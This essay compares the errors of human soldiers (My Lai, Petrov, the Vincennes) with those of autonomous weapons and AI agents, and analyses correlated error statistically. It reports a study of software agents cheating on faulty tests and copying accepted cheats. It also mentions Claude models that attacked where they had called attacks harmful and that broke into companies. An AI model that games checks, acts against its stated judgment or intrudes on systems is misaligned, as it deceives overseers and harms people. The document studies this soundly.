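On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers in and around My Lai, in South Vietnam. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, which condenses the US Army's own inquiry, the orders changed as they were passed down. The task force commander told his officers to burn houses and kill livestock, and said nothing about protecting civilians. By the time Captain Ernest Medina briefed Charlie Company, revenge had become part of the mission, and the men understood that they would find only the enemy there. *The My Lai Massacre* calls the killings a "crime of obedience", but notes that orders are rarely very clear by the time they reach the people who carry them out.

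At My Lai, soldiers who had heard the same briefing behaved very differently. Army investigators concluded that 33 of Charlie Company's 105 men took part in the massacre, according to Digital History, though the true number may be higher because some witnesses lied or kept silent. Time's *My Lai* describes a private who stopped firing his machine gun into a group of 20 people and refused Lieutenant William Calley's order to resume. Calley took the gun and fired it himself.

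The platoons also responded differently to being called off. The second platoon received an order to stop at about 9.20 and promptly obeyed. The first went on killing until perhaps 10.30, when the order came again. The first platoon may never have received the earlier order, and a historian trying to explain the delay has to consider much the same causes as an engineer whose drone has ignored an abort order.

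Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from another unit, saw the killing from the air. He landed several times to help villagers and try to stop it, then complained to his superiors. Nobody in the companies on the ground reported the crimes, although many of the men had not committed any.

No one could have predicted from Captain Medina's briefing before the My Lai massacre which of his men would shoot. The company was unpredictable in that sense, and some villagers survived because of it.

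### Petrov, the Vincennes and a Ranger platoon

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Just over three weeks earlier, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet military had shot down an airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people. Anyone who used the shootdown to predict how a Soviet officer would treat an ambiguous warning would probably have been wrong about Petrov.

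On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, misread correct data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its computers showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending, as an attacking fighter might. Navy investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data could have played a major part. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, was following the same aircraft and did not consider it a threat. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by believing software that was wrong.

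*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point in October 2026, is a former Ranger platoon leader's account of making such an error himself. In August 2009, Ramos was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

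Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge". He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to cause errors. His story supports human accountability better than it supports human judgment. His judgment failed even though he had air support, elite troops and several sources that agreed, and he thinks a system that flagged contradictions might have helped. But he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

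### Reasons invented afterwards

Commanders can foresee much of what their soldiers do because the two have so much in common. They know that soldiers want to live and protect their friends. Training gives a platoon habits that any officer from the same army would recognise. Fear of punishment gives even a reluctant soldier a reason to obey, although it can be a weak one. The US Army charged only 13 men over the My Lai massacre and convicted only Lieutenant William Calley.

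A commander can also ask a lieutenant before a mission what she would do if a bus came round the bend, and correct her if the answer is wrong. A camera drone can't answer, and although a language agent can answer fluently, its answer may be a poor guide to what it will do. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked in situations where it had described an attack as harmful.

Kovite (2019), a military lawyer, argues in *I, Black Box* that human reasoning is also a black box. She doubts people's accounts of their own decisions because they make up explanations afterwards without realising it. In one experiment she describes, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but explained the choice by saying, for instance, that their mother used it. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographs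 and then had to explain their choice. When the experimenter secretly gave them the other photograph, they noticed only a quarter of the time and otherwise readily explained why they preferred a woman they had not chosen.

Petrov gave sensible reasons for his decision. Five missiles seemed too few for an attack, the system was new, the alert had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radar showed nothing. But he also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects that the feeling came before the reasons.

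This is a serious objection to the view that questioning a soldier reveals what caused the soldier's actions, but a weaker objection to using questioning to forecast what a soldier will do. Kovite notes that people are often right about what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and they find it plausible. A bus full of civilians is noticeable, and a soldier would find it a plausible influence.

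Kovite also expected well-designed machines to avoid some human errors. Before an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, a member of its crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban held the compound, so the people outside must be hostile, which assumed what the crew member was questioning. She thought a machine was unlikely to reason this way. That may be true of a simple program, but the Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 also interpreted evidence to suit what they were already doing.

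Machines do have one large advantage, because investigators can return an agent to the moment before its decision, change a single fact and run it again many times. No one could do that with Petrov, so nobody can know whether he would have reported an attack if the screen had shown fifty missiles.

### Ten errors, or none, or a thousand

Even if a soldier and a machine were equally likely to make a mistake, an army of machines could behave very differently from an army of soldiers.

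Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target in a battle, and that their errors are independent. They will make 10 errors on average, give or take about 3. Fewer than 1 in 500 battles would have more than 20 errors, and even fewer would have none.

If 1,000 drones running the same program replaced the soldiers, and something made them all err together in 1 per cent of battles, the average would still be 10 errors per battle. But 99 battles out of 100 would have no errors, and the other would have 1,000. An army could easily conclude that the drones never err, because it would have a 37 per cent chance of fighting 100 battles without seeing an error.

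Both examples are extreme. Soldiers share briefings, rumours and officers, so their errors are never fully independent. Drones over different roads see different things, so they won't all fail at once. The cases in between depend on the correlation ρ, which is 0 when one error makes another no more likely and 1 when all err together. For n soldiers or drones that each err with probability p, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number of errors typically strays from its average, is

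√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation between any two (ρ) | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

In a force of a thousand, a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the spread, though it would be almost impossible to notice by watching two soldiers or two drones.

Putting a person in charge of each drone reduces the correlation only if those people have independent information. A thousand supervisors who believed the same false report could all approve the same wrong attack. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) observes that people who want a human in the loop usually imagine someone like Petrov, and he contrasts this with an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. An analyst using AI wrongly reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear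 weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board the ship and already had aircraft in the air before anyone found the mistake.

Commanders could also limit the damage by dividing the 1,000 drones among ten programs that fail independently. About one battle in ten would then have at least 100 errors, but 1,000 errors in one battle would be practically impossible. Or they could send 50 drones ahead and hold back the rest until someone had checked what the first group hit. If the fault appeared immediately, it would cause 50 errors instead of 1,000, and the average per battle would fall from 10 errors to 0.5.

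### Cheating that spreads

Correlation can come from copying as well as from identical software, since agents that can see one another's work may copy one another's mistakes. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 software agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents' instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to recognise the test and return the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

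These two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the records came from real teammates and some problems may have been easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore planted the records in a later experiment. A planted record of one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was so high largely because of one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when it was left out.

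An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, so not all software agents follow bad examples. If a force used one model throughout, its machines could all ignore a bad example, or nearly all of them could copy the first one to misbehave.

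Groups of people show a similar pattern, and Vaid's explanation draws on research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing others do so. In one version of Milgram's experiment, when two actors playing fellow "teachers" refused to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts, compared with 25 when they were alone with the experimenter. When the actors urged them on, 29 did. At My Lai, an officer gave the order and then fired the gun himself, which is a far stronger sign of acceptance than a label in a file. Even so, by the investigators' count, most of Charlie Company did not join in.

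That does not show that soldiers resist bad examples better than software does. Cheating on a programming test harms nobody, whereas the soldiers would have had to kill children. No experiment puts both in the same position, and Vaid tested only coding tasks.

AI agents forget more easily than people. Agents that had seen a cheat be accepted cheated on their next problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. A commander could restart a fleet of agents between missions, but could not erase soldiers' memories of the misconduct their platoon tolerated.

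### Which comparison is fair?

Bo (2025), replying to Heller, challenges the whole "Humans vs. AWS" comparison and the promise of unprecedented accuracy attached to it. Naming a single winner is misleading, because the answer depends on what is being compared.

Average error is a reasonable measure of the risk to a family living beside a targeted road. If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of hitting their house by mistake, it matters little to them whether other drones would make the same mistake that day. If machines erred half as often as soldiers in the same conditions, it would be hard to justify sending soldiers just because people are easier to understand.

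The kind of error matters too. A camera-guided drone will not take revenge for a dead friend or rape anyone, as men of the second platoon did at My Lai, but it may keep bombing ambulances long after a soldier would have noticed the stretchers. Armies have centuries of experience with fear, fatigue and anger, and have built training and discipline around them, but they have very little experience with the mistakes of a new neural network.

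Machines are easier to correct between battles because one update can repair every copy, although it can also give every copy a new fault. People are easier to correct during a battle, at least while some of them are willing to object. Thompson landed his helicopter to protect civilians at My Lai without first having to find out why soldiers were killing them.

A government deciding whether to field thousands of identical weapons should give more weight to the worst case than to the average. A state can survive ten mistaken attacks in each of a hundred battles, but a thousand in one afternoon could destroy a town or start another war. So machines may need to meet a higher standard than people, even though people are unpredictable too. Suppose a government wanted the chance of 100 or more errors in a battle to be below one in 10,000. A thousand soldiers who each err independently 1 per cent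 of the time would already meet that standard. A thousand drones that always err together would need an error rate less than a hundredth of the soldiers', unless their commanders kept fewer than 100 of them in the air at once.
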